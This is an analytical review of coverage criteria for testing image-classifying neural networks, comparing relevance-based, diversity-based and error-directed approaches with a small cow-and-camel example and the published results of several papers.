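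Each test covers only one combination, so the 10,000 images in the standard digit test set can cover at most about 14% of the 69,984 combinations. Scores therefore fall steeply as m rises. On LeNet-4, the same test set scored 58.8% at m = 6, 26.9% at m = 8 and 13.5% at m = 10. A tester can't interpret a score without knowing m. Gerasimou and colleagues suggest a larger m for safety-critical systems, where finer testing may be worth the effort, but leave the choice to the tester.

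### The small network again

At m = 1, the criterion uses only n1, with cluster centres at 0.2 and 0.9. The starting input has n1 = 0.2 and covers the lower cluster, for a score of 1/2. Adding the shape variant, which raises n1 to 0.9, covers the upper cluster and brings the score to 2/2. Adding the background variant instead leaves the score at 1/2, because it changes only n2.

| Neurons counted | Starting input | With shape variant | With background variant |
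|---|---|---|---|
| n1 only (m = 1) | 1/2 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| n1 and n2 (m = 2) | 1/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |

At m = 1, importance-driven coverage gives credit for the change that alters the answer but none for the background variant, which received some credit even under sign-sign coverage.

The criterion uses relevance to choose neurons but then treats all the chosen ones alike. At m = 2, it therefore counts n2 as much as n1, even though n2 has no effect on y. In a real network few neurons have a total relevance of exactly zero, so a tester has to decide how much relevance a neuron needs to be included.

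A criterion that counts too few neurons can also miss useful tests. In the altered network, where y = 2·n1 + n2, the total relevance over the four training inputs is 4.4 for n1 and 2.2 for n2. With m = 1, the criterion again ignores n2, so the tester gets no credit for the background variant, which this network misclassifies. With m = 2, the tester gets credit for it.

### Evidence that the chosen neurons matter

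To test their method of choosing neurons, Gerasimou and colleagues altered the pixels that mattered most to each decision, up to a tenth of the image. They then measured how far the activations of the important neurons moved, compared with those of an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the average distances.

| Network | Important neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
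| LeNet-4 | 4.79 | 1.09 |
| LeNet-5 | 4.18 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 112.03 | 47.22 |
| Dave-2 | 2.83 | 1.16 |

The important neurons moved between two and five times as far. This supports the method less than it seems to. Relevance grows with activation, so the method tends to select neurons with large activations, which have more room to move however the image changes. Relevance propagation also chose both the neurons and the pixels, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. Altering random pixels as well would have shown whether these neurons respond specifically to relevant changes or to any change.

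They also scored test sets after adding either noisy or adversarial images. LeNet-4's score at m = 6 rose from 58.8% to 62.0% with noisy images, and to between 62.8% and 66.5% with adversarial images, depending on which of four attacks produced them. The three digit classifiers still classified about 97% of the noisy images correctly, so the score did rise more for images that fooled the network, but with the weakest attack the difference was only 0.8 percentage points. In a separate comparison, adding noise to the pixels that a network relies on most raised the score slightly more than adding it to random pixels.

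### Critical decision paths

Importance-driven coverage uses one fixed set of neurons in one layer for every input. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that a network reaches different decisions by different routes, much as an ordinary program follows different branches. Their criterion, neuron path coverage, identifies a route for each input separately.

They use relevance propagation too. In each layer, they take neurons with positive relevance, starting with the most relevant, until their total relevance exceeds a share α of the output score. The selected neurons from all layers make up the input's critical decision path. A lower α gives a narrower path.

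Comparing each test with the path of every training input would take too long, so Xie and colleagues use k-means to sort the training paths for each class the network can predict into k groups. They merge each group into one path, keeping only neurons that appear in more than a share β of the group's paths. One merged path might represent white dogs, and another might represent dogs with long ears.

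Structure-based neuron path coverage compares the neurons in a test's path with those in each merged path for the class the network predicts. If P and Q are the two sets of neurons in a given layer, their similarity is

J = |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|

Two paths that each contain three neurons in a layer and share two of them have a similarity of 2/4. The criterion divides the range from 0 to 1 into B equal levels and counts the levels that the tests reach:

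coverage(Y) = (number of levels reached) / (c·k·L·B)

where c is the number of classes and L the number of layers. A test earns credit if its path resembles a merged path to a degree that no earlier test did.

Activation-based neuron path coverage accounts for how strongly the neurons respond. In each group, it finds the training input whose path is most similar to the test input's, then measures the distance between the two inputs' activations along the merged path. It divides these distances into levels up to a fixed limit, as surprise coverage does. Two inputs that follow the same path can therefore still count as different behaviour.

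Neither form leads to a combinatorial explosion. For their MNIST classifier, Xie and colleagues used ten classes, four groups per class and 200 levels per group, so each layer adds 8,000 levels to cover.

They checked the paths by setting neurons to zero and recording how often the network's answer changed. On MNIST with α = 0.8, a path contained 12.8% of the neurons in each layer on average. Zeroing the neurons in the path changed 95.8% of answers, while zeroing all the others changed only 1.9%. They also divided each path into fifths by relevance and zeroed one fifth at a time. Here are the percentages of answers that changed.

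| Data and network | Most relevant fifth | Least relevant fifth |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 99.13 | 49.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 9.13 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 97.94 | 22.64 |
| House numbers, AlexNet | 99.96 | 15.95 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, VGG16 | 73.22 | 6.21 |

This is better evidence than the distances that Gerasimou and colleagues measured, because the experiment silences the same number of neurons each time and records changes in the answer itself. It shows that relevance propagation usually ranks neurons in a sensible order. In the 12-layer network, however, silencing a whole path changed every answer, while silencing the most relevant fifth of the path's neurons changed fewer than one in ten. The decision seems to depend on many neurons together, so a short list of important ones would summarize it poorly.

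The evidence for grouping paths within a class is weaker. On MNIST, the average similarity was 0.708 between paths in the same group. It was only 0.381 between paths in different groups of the same class, about as low as the 0.391 between different classes. Xie and colleagues conclude that a network can recognise the same digit in different ways, and one of their groups did consist of fours that look like nines. But k-means groups similar paths together, so some gap between groups would appear even if the divisions meant little.

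To test the criterion as a whole, the researchers replaced between 1% and 10% of a 1,000-image test set with images that the network gets wrong. Both forms of neuron path coverage generally rose with the share of errors, and more steadily than importance-driven coverage. The test set stayed the same size, so the rise was not caused by adding more images. But the graphs rescale each criterion's changes to a common range, so a steady line may represent a very small rise.

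Xie and colleagues also found that structure-based coverage correlated with how evenly a test set's predictions were spread across classes. With 500 inputs, the average correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.23 for importance-driven coverage. The formula for structure-based coverage largely guarantees such a correlation because it gives each predicted class an equal number of levels. A test set that the network assigns entirely to one of ten classes therefore can't score above 10%.

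### Features weighted by a Bayesian network

A criterion can also keep every unit but give some more weight. In *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues do this with hidden features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons. They extract two to five features from each chosen layer with a standard statistical technique, such as principal component analysis, and divide each feature's range into intervals.

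They then build a Bayesian network, a graph that records how the probability of each feature's values depends on the features in the layer before. To find a feature's importance, they disturb it and measure how much the probabilities in the graph change. If P is the original distribution, P′_f the distribution after disturbing feature f, and δ a measure of the distance between them, the weight of f is

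w_f = δ(P, P′_f) / Σ_g δ(P, P′_g)

where g runs over all the features. The weights add up to 1. The coverage score is

coverage(Y) = Σ_f w_f · (share of f's intervals that Y exercises)

With equal weights, this becomes an earlier criterion by Berthier and others. A second version counts combinations of a feature's interval with the intervals of the features in the previous layer. With two features per layer and three intervals each, every feature after the first layer has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations.

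The method first extracts features and then weights them, and it considers relevance only in the weighting. It extracts features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. If the background causes large variation in a layer and the animal's shape causes only a little, the method may extract a background feature and miss the shape altogether. Weighting cannot correct this because it applies only to features already extracted. A feature can also receive weight for influencing other hidden features, even if its effect on the final answer is small.

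Another problem is that adding tests can lower the score, which violates the rule of monotonicity. An interval counts only if the test set reaches it with a probability of at least ε, which is 0.01 in one worked example. If one test out of 50 reaches an interval, its probability is 0.02 and it counts. Adding 100 tests that fall elsewhere lowers the probability to 1/150, or about 0.007, and the interval stops counting.

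As evidence, Alshareef and colleagues ran a test generator for up to 100 rounds on two image classifiers, one for clothing and one for CIFAR-10. Only two of 256 runs reached full coverage with the unweighted criteria, and they asked whether the missing features might be vital. Final scores were generally higher with the weighted criteria. In one run on the clothing classifier, the unweighted score rose from 0.81 to 0.84 and the weighted score from 0.84 to 0.90. The generator found one adversarial example with the unweighted criterion and three with the weighted one.

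The higher scores do not show that the testing was better, because the generator targeted the intervals with the highest weights first, and a score that gives those intervals the most weight will rise faster. Alshareef (2023), in *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, says that the weights guaranteed coverage of the most crucial components. This claim is too strong, because a score of 0.8 is possible even when a feature of weight 0.2 is entirely untested.

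### Causal relations between neurons

Ji, Ma and Yuan (2023), in *CC*, object that earlier criteria don't represent how one neuron influences the next, and so don't capture how neurons jointly produce a prediction. Their causality-aware coverage treats the network as a graph in which an arrow from one neuron to another means the first affects the second. They infer these relations using causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating real effects from correlation. A test set scores higher the more new causal relations it adds. Ji's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems*, describes the score as a measure of how well the tests exercise the relations in the graph.

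Standard causal inference is difficult to apply to a large network, so Ji and colleagues added several shortcuts. They tested the criterion on varied real-world inputs, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs, which contain a hidden trigger that someone trained the network to respond to. They report that it outperformed earlier criteria in various settings with a moderate amount of computation.

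Backdoor inputs are a good test for this approach, because the trigger changes the answer by a route that ordinary inputs rarely use. But some causal relations never reach the output, such as the one between b and n2 in the small network. To count only what drives the decision, a criterion that counts causal relations has to exclude these.

### The boundary between classes

Deep boundary coverage concentrates on the places where the network's answer changes. Kao and colleagues implemented it in ADEPT, a tool for scoring test sets that they released in 2026. They trace the approach to DeepBoundary, a 2022 method by Liu and others that looks at how far test inputs lie from the decision boundary. (ADEPT does not include importance-driven coverage. The "IDC" in its list of criteria is input distribution coverage.)

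The tool first locates points on the boundary between each pair of classes by bisection, a search that repeatedly halves an interval. In the small network, the search could start from the starting input, at s = 0.2, and the shape variant, at s = 0.9. The midpoint, s = 0.55, gives y = 1.1 and the answer "cow", so the boundary lies between 0.2 and 0.55. The next midpoint, 0.375, gives "camel", so the boundary lies between 0.375 and 0.55. Further steps approach 0.5, where the answer changes. The tester sets how narrow the range must become and how many points to look for between each pair of classes. The coverage score is the share of the boundary that the test inputs cover.

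Relevance can be defined without choosing any neurons, by counting a change as relevant if it moves an input towards or across the decision boundary. In the original network, the background change does neither, because the starting input and the variant are both 0.3 from the boundary at s = 0.5. In the altered network, the boundary is the line 2s + b = 1, and the same background change crosses it.

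Kao and colleagues describe how their tool works but offer no experiment on whether deep boundary coverage finds more errors. A network can be confidently wrong far from any boundary, and tests that stay close to the boundary would miss those errors.

### How the choice of what matters can go wrong

Importance-driven coverage and neuron path coverage both use relevance propagation, one of several attribution methods, which divide responsibility for an output among neurons or pixels. Gerasimou and colleagues name two others, DeepLift and L2X, and leave the comparison to later work. They also ranked neurons only by total relevance, although their procedure allows other rankings. A different method could select different neurons and so give the same test set a different score on the same network.

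The choice of layer also has a large effect on the score. Gerasimou and colleagues scored the standard digit test set in different layers of LeNet-4, using four important neurons per layer. The score was 33.9% in the first convolutional layer, 81.6% in the second and 86.0% in the fully connected layer after them. (Convolutional layers detect the same small pattern anywhere in an image, and each neuron in a fully connected layer receives the whole output of the previous layer.) On LeNet-5, adding images with noise on their most relevant pixels raised the score by 3.1 percentage points in the first layer and 7.6 in the last hidden layer.

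They take these results to confirm that deeper layers extract more meaningful features, and so recommend the last hidden layer. The larger response to added images fits this explanation. The difference in starting scores is harder to interpret, because a layer whose neurons form fewer clusters has fewer combinations to cover, which alone raises its score.

Neuron path coverage uses many layers, so the tester doesn't have to choose one, but its results depend on its other settings. On the house-number classifier, with one group per class and β = 0.9, silencing the merged paths changed only 50.9% of answers, and silencing everything else changed 37.6%. With four groups per class and β = 0.6, the figures were 99.5% and 4.4%. Xie and colleagues sensibly use this silencing test to choose the settings, but a tester has to repeat it for each network.

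The most serious problem is probably that adding up relevance over the training set favours neurons that contribute a little on most inputs over neurons that decide the output on a few. Suppose the small network had a third neuron n3, so that y = 2·n1 + 5·n3, and that n3 is active on only five of 1,000 training photographs, with an activation of 0.8 on each. Its total relevance would be 5 × 5 × 0.8 = 20. If n1's average activation is 0.55, its total would be 1,100. At m = 1, importance-driven coverage would ignore n3, even though n3 adds 4 to the score on those five photographs, which is enough by itself to force the answer "cow".

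Neuron path coverage handles this case better. A photograph that activates n3 has an unusual critical path, which can count toward coverage because its similarity to the merged paths is low. Importance-driven coverage could include n3 only by raising m, which multiplies the number of combinations and adds neurons that hardly affect the answer.

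## The view that diversity should be measured directly

Importance-driven coverage and similar criteria depend on choosing which neurons or paths matter, and that choice can be wrong. Other researchers avoid the choice by measuring how varied a test set is. Some measure how widely the tests spread the activations in each layer. Others measure how much the inputs differ from one another, without using the network.

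### The spread of activations in a layer

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021; published version 2023) argue that the smallest meaningful unit of a network is a layer, because its neurons process the input together. They derive their criterion, neural coverage (NLC), from eight requirements that they think any coverage criterion should meet.

Four of these concern what to measure. A criterion should treat activations as continuous numbers, since thresholds discard most of the information in them. It should capture how neurons vary together, which Yuan and colleagues compare to the way statements inside an "if" block execute together. It should describe the distribution of a whole layer's activations, which reflects what the network has learned to do. And it should respond to density, since a combination of activations can lie in a sparsely filled region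 even when each neuron stays within its normal range.

The other four requirements are practical. A criterion should be able to use the training data, run as matrix operations, update cheaply as each test arrives and have no settings for the tester to choose. Yuan and colleagues found that test generators spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage, and that rewriting the older criteria as matrix operations made the calculation over 100 times faster. They judge NLC to be the only one of 13 criteria that meets all eight requirements. None of the eight concerns whether the variation affects the network's answer.

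NLC starts with the variance of each neuron. If a(i, x) is the activation of neuron i on test x, and ā(i) is its average over the test set, then

var(i) = average over x of (a(i, x) − ā(i))²

The covariance of two neurons measures how far they move together:

cov(i, j) = average over x of (a(i, x) − ā(i))·(a(j, x) − ā(j))

It is positive if the neurons tend to rise together, negative if one rises as the other falls, and equal to the variance when i and j are the same neuron. For a layer l with m_l neurons, these numbers form a table with m_l rows and m_l columns, called the covariance matrix. NLC adds up their absolute values, divides by the size of the table and sums over the layers:

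NLC(T) = Σ_l (1/m_l²) · Σ_i Σ_j |cov(i, j)|

Yuan and colleagues give a two-neuron example in which a cloud of activations has an inner sum of 13.2. Adding a few outliers within each neuron's usual range raises the sum to 13.4, although they would not increase neuron boundary coverage. Adding a separate cluster raises it to 14.6, while adding points near the middle of the cloud leaves it unchanged.

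### Where the sensitivity to the decision comes from

In the cow-and-camel network, n1 copies the animal's shape, n2 copies the background, and y = 2·n1. n1 is 0.2 on the starting input and 0.9 on the shape variant. The mean is 0.55, so the variance is 0.35² = 0.1225. Neuron n2 stays at 0.2, so its variance and the covariance are both 0, and the hidden layer contributes 0.1225/4, or about 0.031. If the background variant replaces the shape variant, n2 varies instead of n1, and the hidden layer's contribution is the same.

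The two variants differ only if the output counts as a layer. The table gives each layer's contribution for the starting input plus one variant. It also includes the altered network, which misclassifies the background variant.

| Layer | With shape variant | With background variant |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer, both networks | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Output, original network (y = 2·n1) | 0.49 | 0 |
| Output, altered network (y = 2·n1 + n2) | 0.49 | 0.12 |

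In the original network, NLC including the output is therefore 0.52 for the relevant change and 0.03 for the irrelevant one. This difference comes entirely from counting y, not from the variances and covariances of the hidden neurons. K-multisection coverage would also separate the variants if it counted y.

Yuan and colleagues evidently included the output layer when they computed NLC for the networks they tested. They list the number of neurons in each image classifier for a 10-class version and a 1,000-class version, and the larger version always has exactly 990 more, one for each extra class. When Kim and colleagues split NLC by layer, the output layer supplied over 89% of the total in every network and data set they tried, so in practice NLC mostly measures how much the class scores vary.

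Kim and colleagues consider this a defect because NLC was supposed to reflect every layer, and a single layer dominates it. They suggest reporting each layer separately. For a tester who wants decision-relevant diversity, though, this unintended imbalance is probably NLC's most useful property.

The output's variance is still an imprecise guide to the decision. It measures relevance to the model, so in the altered network the background variant scores 0.12 because the network wrongly relies on the background. This score is useful for finding errors, but it doesn't show whether the change in output was justified. The variance also depends on how far y moves, regardless of whether the answer changes. In the original network, two camels with s = 0.1 and s = 0.45 give a variance of 0.1225, while a camel at 0.45 and a cow at 0.55 give only 0.01.

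### Faults in the formula

NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. Yuan and colleagues address this by updating it only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the tests, the gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

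Differences of this size might be tolerable, but the update rule can also discard the tests that matter. Suppose a tester starts with two familiar scenes, a camel in the desert at (0.2, 0.2) and a cow in a pasture at (0.9, 0.9). Both variances and the covariance are 0.1225, so the hidden layer contributes 0.1225. Adding a camel in a pasture, at (0.2, 0.9), lowers this to 0.082. In the altered network, it also lowers the output's contribution from 1.10 to 0.76. The rule therefore discards the camel in the pasture, even though the altered network misclassifies it as a cow.

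One problem is that the formula adds covariances to variances, so neurons that move together raise the score. A pair of neurons, each with a variance of 1, contributes 0.5 if they vary independently and 1 if they move in step. A test set in which shape and background always change together therefore gets a higher hidden-layer score (0.1225) than one containing all four combinations of the two animals and the two backgrounds (0.061). The ranking should be reversed for a tester who wants to know which of the two features the network relies on.

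Kim and colleagues criticise the same sum on other grounds. It counts each covariance between two different neurons twice, and it can be the same for quite different patterns of correlation. They give two covariance matrices for three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In one, n1 and n2 have a covariance of 1, as do n2 and n3. In the other, only n1 and n3 are correlated, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values of the entries add up to 16 in both matrices.

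They propose using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead. For two neurons, this is var(1)·var(2) − cov(1, 2)², and in general it measures the volume over which the activations spread. The determinant is 56 for their first matrix and 48 for their second. It also ranks the animal scenes correctly, with 0 for the two familiar scenes and 0.015 for all four combinations.

But the determinant is 0 for the starting input plus either variant, because only one neuron varies. It is also 0 whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, which would make it unusable for many wide layers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant takes longer to compute and would not fix NLC's other faults, including the lack of a known maximum.

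### NLC as a guide to making new inputs

A generator doesn't need a percentage or a stopping point. It needs a signal that favours some alterations over others, and it handles inputs one after another anyway. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC remains useful for this purpose, apart from the problem of falling scores, and they call Yuan and colleagues' experiment on it properly designed. (They are much more critical of the experiments on scoring existing test sets, particularly the use of noisy copies of images as an example of low diversity.)

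The experiment started from 1,000 test images. At each step the generator picked an image and tried up to 50 random alterations, such as changes in brightness, rotation, blurring or artistic style. It added to its pool the first altered image that raised coverage and stayed within a limit on pixel changes. It stopped after 10,000 steps or six hours. The table shows how many of the resulting images ResNet50, a large image classifier, misclassified. Cluster-based coverage, an older criterion, counts groups of activations that lie more than a set distance apart.

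| Guide | CIFAR-10: errors / images | ImageNet: errors / images |
|---|---|---|
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| Cluster-based coverage | 37 / 52 | 7,902 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| Random alteration | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |

NLC also led to the widest range of wrong answers. On ImageNet, these answers covered 732 classes, compared with 711 for top-k neuron patterns and 595 for random alteration. NLC's images also scored best on two standard measures of how natural images look.

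This is fairly strong evidence that NLC steers a generator towards errors. The comparison with random alteration is less well controlled than the others, because the random generator had no limit on pixel changes. Where a limit was used, it applied only to the difference between each image and the one it was made from, so changes could accumulate over many steps until the original label no longer clearly applied.

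Most of the alterations were irrelevant to the task, since a blurred or rotated cat is still a cat. A generator guided by NLC kept those that increased the spread of activations, and the class scores contribute most of NLC. The generator therefore mostly selected irrelevant changes that moved the network's output, which is a sensible way to look for spurious features. The experiment doesn't show that NLC would lead a generator to vary the features that should change the answer.

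### Measuring inputs without running the network

A coverage score based on activations applies only to the network it was measured on. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out that developers may retrain a network hundreds of times, and that a small change in its design can greatly alter the coverage of the same tests. For example, some neurons use a function whose output is always above 0, so a single input activates nearly all of them at a threshold of 0. Coverage would be far lower with a function that ranges from −1 to 1, even if the network performed equally well.

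Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, add that testers often can't see inside a network that another company supplies, and that running it on a huge pool of unlabelled images takes a lot of computation. They tried three measures that use only the inputs and recommend geometric diversity, mainly because they found it was associated with more faults.

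Geometric diversity requires a list of features for each image. Aghababaeyan and colleagues obtain one by running the image through VGG-16, a separate network that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet, and recording the activations just after its last convolutional layer. They rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 over the test set. If V is the table with one row per image and one column per feature, the diversity of the set S is

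G(S) = det(V·Vᵀ)

Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant. Each row of V represents an image as an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature. For two images, G is the squared area of the parallelogram that their arrows span, and for more images it is a squared volume. Similar images have arrows that point in nearly the same direction, so the area or volume is small. The determinant can be too large for a computer to represent, so they use its logarithm.

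In the small network the inputs s and b already run from 0 to 1 and can serve as the features. The starting input (0.2, 0.2) and the shape variant (0.9, 0.2) give

G = (0.2·0.2 − 0.2·0.9)² = (−0.14)² = 0.0196

With the background variant (0.2, 0.9), the difference in brackets is +0.14 and G is again 0.0196. G would be the same for the altered network or any other, because the formula contains no term for the network under test.

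Geometric diversity can compare test sets of equal size, but it does not meet the requirements for a coverage criterion. The starting input alone has G = 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and adding either variant lowers the score. The score is 0 for any set that contains two identical images or has more images than features, as the set of all three inputs here does. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deal with these zero scores by removing duplicates and taking features from the deepest layer of VGG-16 that supplies enough of them. The formula also compares directions from zero. The camel in the desert at (0.2, 0.2) and the cow in a pasture at (0.9, 0.9) lie in the same direction, so together they score 0, even though both the animal and the background differ. Such an exact match is unlikely with thousands of features.

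VGG-16's features are those that helped it classify ImageNet photographs, and they may not be relevant to the network under test. If they include grass and sand, a set of cow photographs with varied backgrounds will score as diverse, whether or not the background affects that network's output.

### Combinations of features in a learned space

Byun and colleagues instead learn the features from the training data, using a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder network is trained to rebuild the image from them. Training also pushes each number towards a bell-shaped distribution around 0. The possible lists form the latent space, and moving through it changes the decoded image gradually. Byun and colleagues divide each of its d dimensions into k intervals and score a test set by the share of the k^d combinations that it covers.

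They illustrate this with handwritten digits, using two dimensions divided into ten intervals each. A small test set that deliberately excluded all 2s and 6s covered 34 of the 100 combinations. They then decoded points from the empty regions, which produced the missing 2s and 6s but also a 0 in a style that the tests lacked. The style of a 0 is irrelevant to the task, but an empty region counts the same whether it corresponds to a missing digit or a missing style.

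The number of combinations becomes unmanageable as dimensions are added. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) puts it at around 10⁸¹ for some of its data. The paper's five-step criterion, also called input distribution coverage, makes the count manageable and excludes unrealistic inputs.

1. A filter rejects any test that looks unlike the training data.
2. An encoder turns each remaining test into a point in the latent space.
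3. The method drops dimensions that hardly vary between inputs, and any point outside the region where nearly all realistic inputs should lie.
4. It divides each remaining dimension into intervals that should be equally likely.
5. It counts the combinations of intervals for every group of t dimensions and divides by the number of combinations that are possible within the region.

With q dimensions and p intervals in each, there are at most C(q, t)·pᵗ combinations, where C(q, t) is the number of ways to choose t dimensions out of q. For 63 dimensions with 20 intervals each and t = 3, the maximum is about 318 million.

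Dola and colleagues work through an example with dSprites, an artificial dataset of images showing small white shapes on a black background. The filter rejects one of the four test images, which is entirely black. The encoder has ten dimensions, five of which hardly vary. Dividing each of the other five into four intervals and taking t = 1 gives 20 intervals to cover. The three remaining images cover 11 of them, for a score of 55%. Two more images, made with the decoder, could cover the other nine.

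Unlike NLC, this criterion has all three formal properties of a coverage score. However, its maximum of 100% may be unreachable, because some intervals might not contain any real inputs.

dSprites also offers a good test of whether the criterion measures variety or just quantity, because its designers built every image from five known features: shape, size, rotation and two coordinates for position. Dola and colleagues compared adding images with a new value of one feature against adding at least nine times as many images with values already present. In one case, about 12,000 images in a new size raised the median score from 60.6% to 70.9%, while about 221,000 more images in the old sizes raised it only to 63.2%. The smaller, more varied addition raised the score more in 585 of 750 comparisons. It did not do so reliably for rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter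 turn.

The score responds to new features, but it treats all features alike. Position is irrelevant if the network's task is to name the shape and is all that matters if the task is to locate it, but a set of images gets the same score for both tasks. This is because Dola and colleagues deliberately chose features that don't depend on the labels, using an autoencoder, which never sees the labels. They note that the same pictures from a car's camera could train one network to predict collisions and another to spot pedestrians, and that different features would be relevant to each.

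Another of their experiments suggests that the score depends little on whether a feature is relevant to the task. They split a set of handwritten digits into those tilting left and those tilting right, a difference that is irrelevant to the task. The two halves scored 36.3% and 32.8%, compared with 59.3% for the full set. They then split a set of clothing images by type of item, which is relevant to the task. Footwear and bags scored 25.2%, other clothing scored 36.7%, and the full set scored 57.0%. The average relative loss was similar in both cases, at 42% for the digits and 46% for the clothing. The comparison is only rough, because the data sets differ and each part is smaller than the whole, but nothing in it suggests that losing a relevant feature lowers the score more than losing an irrelevant one.

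The same holds in the small network. Suppose the autoencoder has learned shape and background as its two dimensions and splits each at 0.5, giving four pairwise combinations. The starting input covers one of them, and adding either variant raises the score to two.

Input distribution coverage also filters out unrealistic inputs. *TEASMA* (2023), a method for judging whether a test set is adequate, uses this coverage as one of its measures and describes the filtering as making the calculation more accurate. Filtering is reasonable for an entirely black image, but it takes over 99% of the coverage measure's computing time with the filter that Dola and colleagues preferred, or about three hours for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

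But suppose all the training photographs show camels in deserts and cows in pastures. A filter trained on them could reject a camel in a pasture as unrealistic, even though such a camel could well exist and the altered network would misclassify it. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) later used combinations in the latent space to generate rare inputs as well as diverse ones. This should help with scenes that are uncommon in the training data, but the latent space may not represent scenes missing from the data.

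## The view that testers should look for errors, not diversity

*Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that variety is the wrong goal, whereas the first three views all give credit for some kind of variety. A tester of an image classifier wants inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so the paper recommends ranking inputs by how likely the classifier is to misclassify them.

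Wang and colleagues borrow a distinction from ordinary software testing. A general-purpose tool is designed to execute as much of a program as possible, because a bug could be anywhere. A directed tool looks for one kind of bug. For example, a tool for finding data races (errors in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other's data) favours inputs that lead to code where this can happen. Wang and colleagues consider network testing a directed task because a network consists of a few simple mathematical operations and because an error is exactly defined as an incorrect class having the highest logit.

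The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a crash also has an exact definition, yet tools that look for crashes often rely on coverage. They do so because it is hard to measure how close a run came to crashing. Neural networks are different because their logits show how close an input is to an error.

### Six measures of closeness to an error

The tester starts with a labelled image x that the network correctly assigns to class i, and alters it in a way that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Let x′ be the altered image and f_j(x′) the logit of class j. The forward margin is

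max over j ≠ i of [f_j(x′) − f_i(x′)]

It is negative while the network is right and becomes positive when a wrong class overtakes the correct one. The forward loss is

−log( e^{f_i(x′)} / Σ_j e^{f_j(x′)} )

The fraction is the probability that the network gives the correct class. Training usually minimizes this same quantity, so a high value suggests an error.

Both measures require running the network on every altered image. The backward margin and backward loss avoid this by using the gradient, which describes how fast a quantity changes as each pixel changes. If g is the quantity to estimate and ∇g(x) its gradient at the original image, then

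g(x′) ≈ g(x) + (x′ − x)·∇g(x)

The tester calculates the gradient once and can then score any number of alterations with little further computation. But the estimate is based on the network's output changing in a straight line, which is roughly true only close to x. The backward measures therefore suit small distortions, where the changes to pixel values are too slight for a person to notice. The forward measures suit natural transformations such as rotation, zoom and brightness changes, which can alter pixel values a great deal. The last two measures, the mixed margin and mixed loss, use the backward version when the change is below a set size and the forward version when it is above.

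The gradient also helps with small distortions, which are far too numerous to try one by one. It directly gives the distortion that raises g the most, by the straight-line estimate. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the tester changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises g. Common adversarial attacks do the same, and Wang and colleagues present them as special cases of directed testing.

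If the cow-and-camel network's logit for "cow" is y and its logit for "camel" is always 1, the forward margin is y − 1 for a camel and 1 − y for a cow.

| Input | Correct answer | Margin when y = 2·n1 | Margin when y = 2·n1 + n2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting input | camel | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Shape variant | cow | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Background variant | camel | −0.6 | +0.3 |

Changing the background raises the forward margin only in the network that relies on it, so the forward margin is sensitive to the decision in a way that neuron coverage is not. However, the shape variant, the only one that changes the correct answer, ranks last in both networks because both classify it easily.

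Wang and colleagues' method would not generate the shape variant from the starting input, because its alterations must preserve the correct answer. It searches for spurious features by looking for task-irrelevant alterations that change the network's output.

### How the measures performed

Wang and colleagues tested eight combinations of network and data set, using handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They compared their measures with several based on diversity, including a modified form of neuron coverage, activation divergence and divergence in the logits. Activation divergence favours altered images whose activations in a middle layer differ most from those of the original.

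In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues used each measure to rank 28 altered versions of every test image. They compared the rankings using a score that is 1 for identical lists and about 0.52 for random ones. For small distortions, the rankings by neuron coverage and forward loss were almost unrelated, with scores of only 0.54 to 0.57. For natural transformations, the scores rose to between 0.66 and 0.75. The backward loss, in contrast, agreed with the forward loss more closely for small distortions (0.88 to 0.94) than for natural transformations (0.55 to 0.76).

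The second experiment used each measure to guide a search. In each of five rounds, the search altered an image in many ways and kept the version with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of images that each of two networks still classified correctly at the end, so a lower number means the search found more errors. Before the search, VGG-16 classified 67.73% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly and LeNet-5 classified 99.01% of the digits correctly.

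| Measure | CIFAR-100, small distortions | CIFAR-100, natural | Digits, small distortions | Digits, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward margin | 59.97 | 0.01 | 91.74 | 0.00 |
| Backward loss | 2.06 | 13.89 | 0.00 | 1.43 |
| Activation divergence | 67.60 | 0.77 | 98.62 | 9.13 |
| Logit divergence | 67.16 | 0.23 | 97.66 | 1.88 |
| Neuron coverage | 67.67 | 4.51 | 98.84 | 77.66 |

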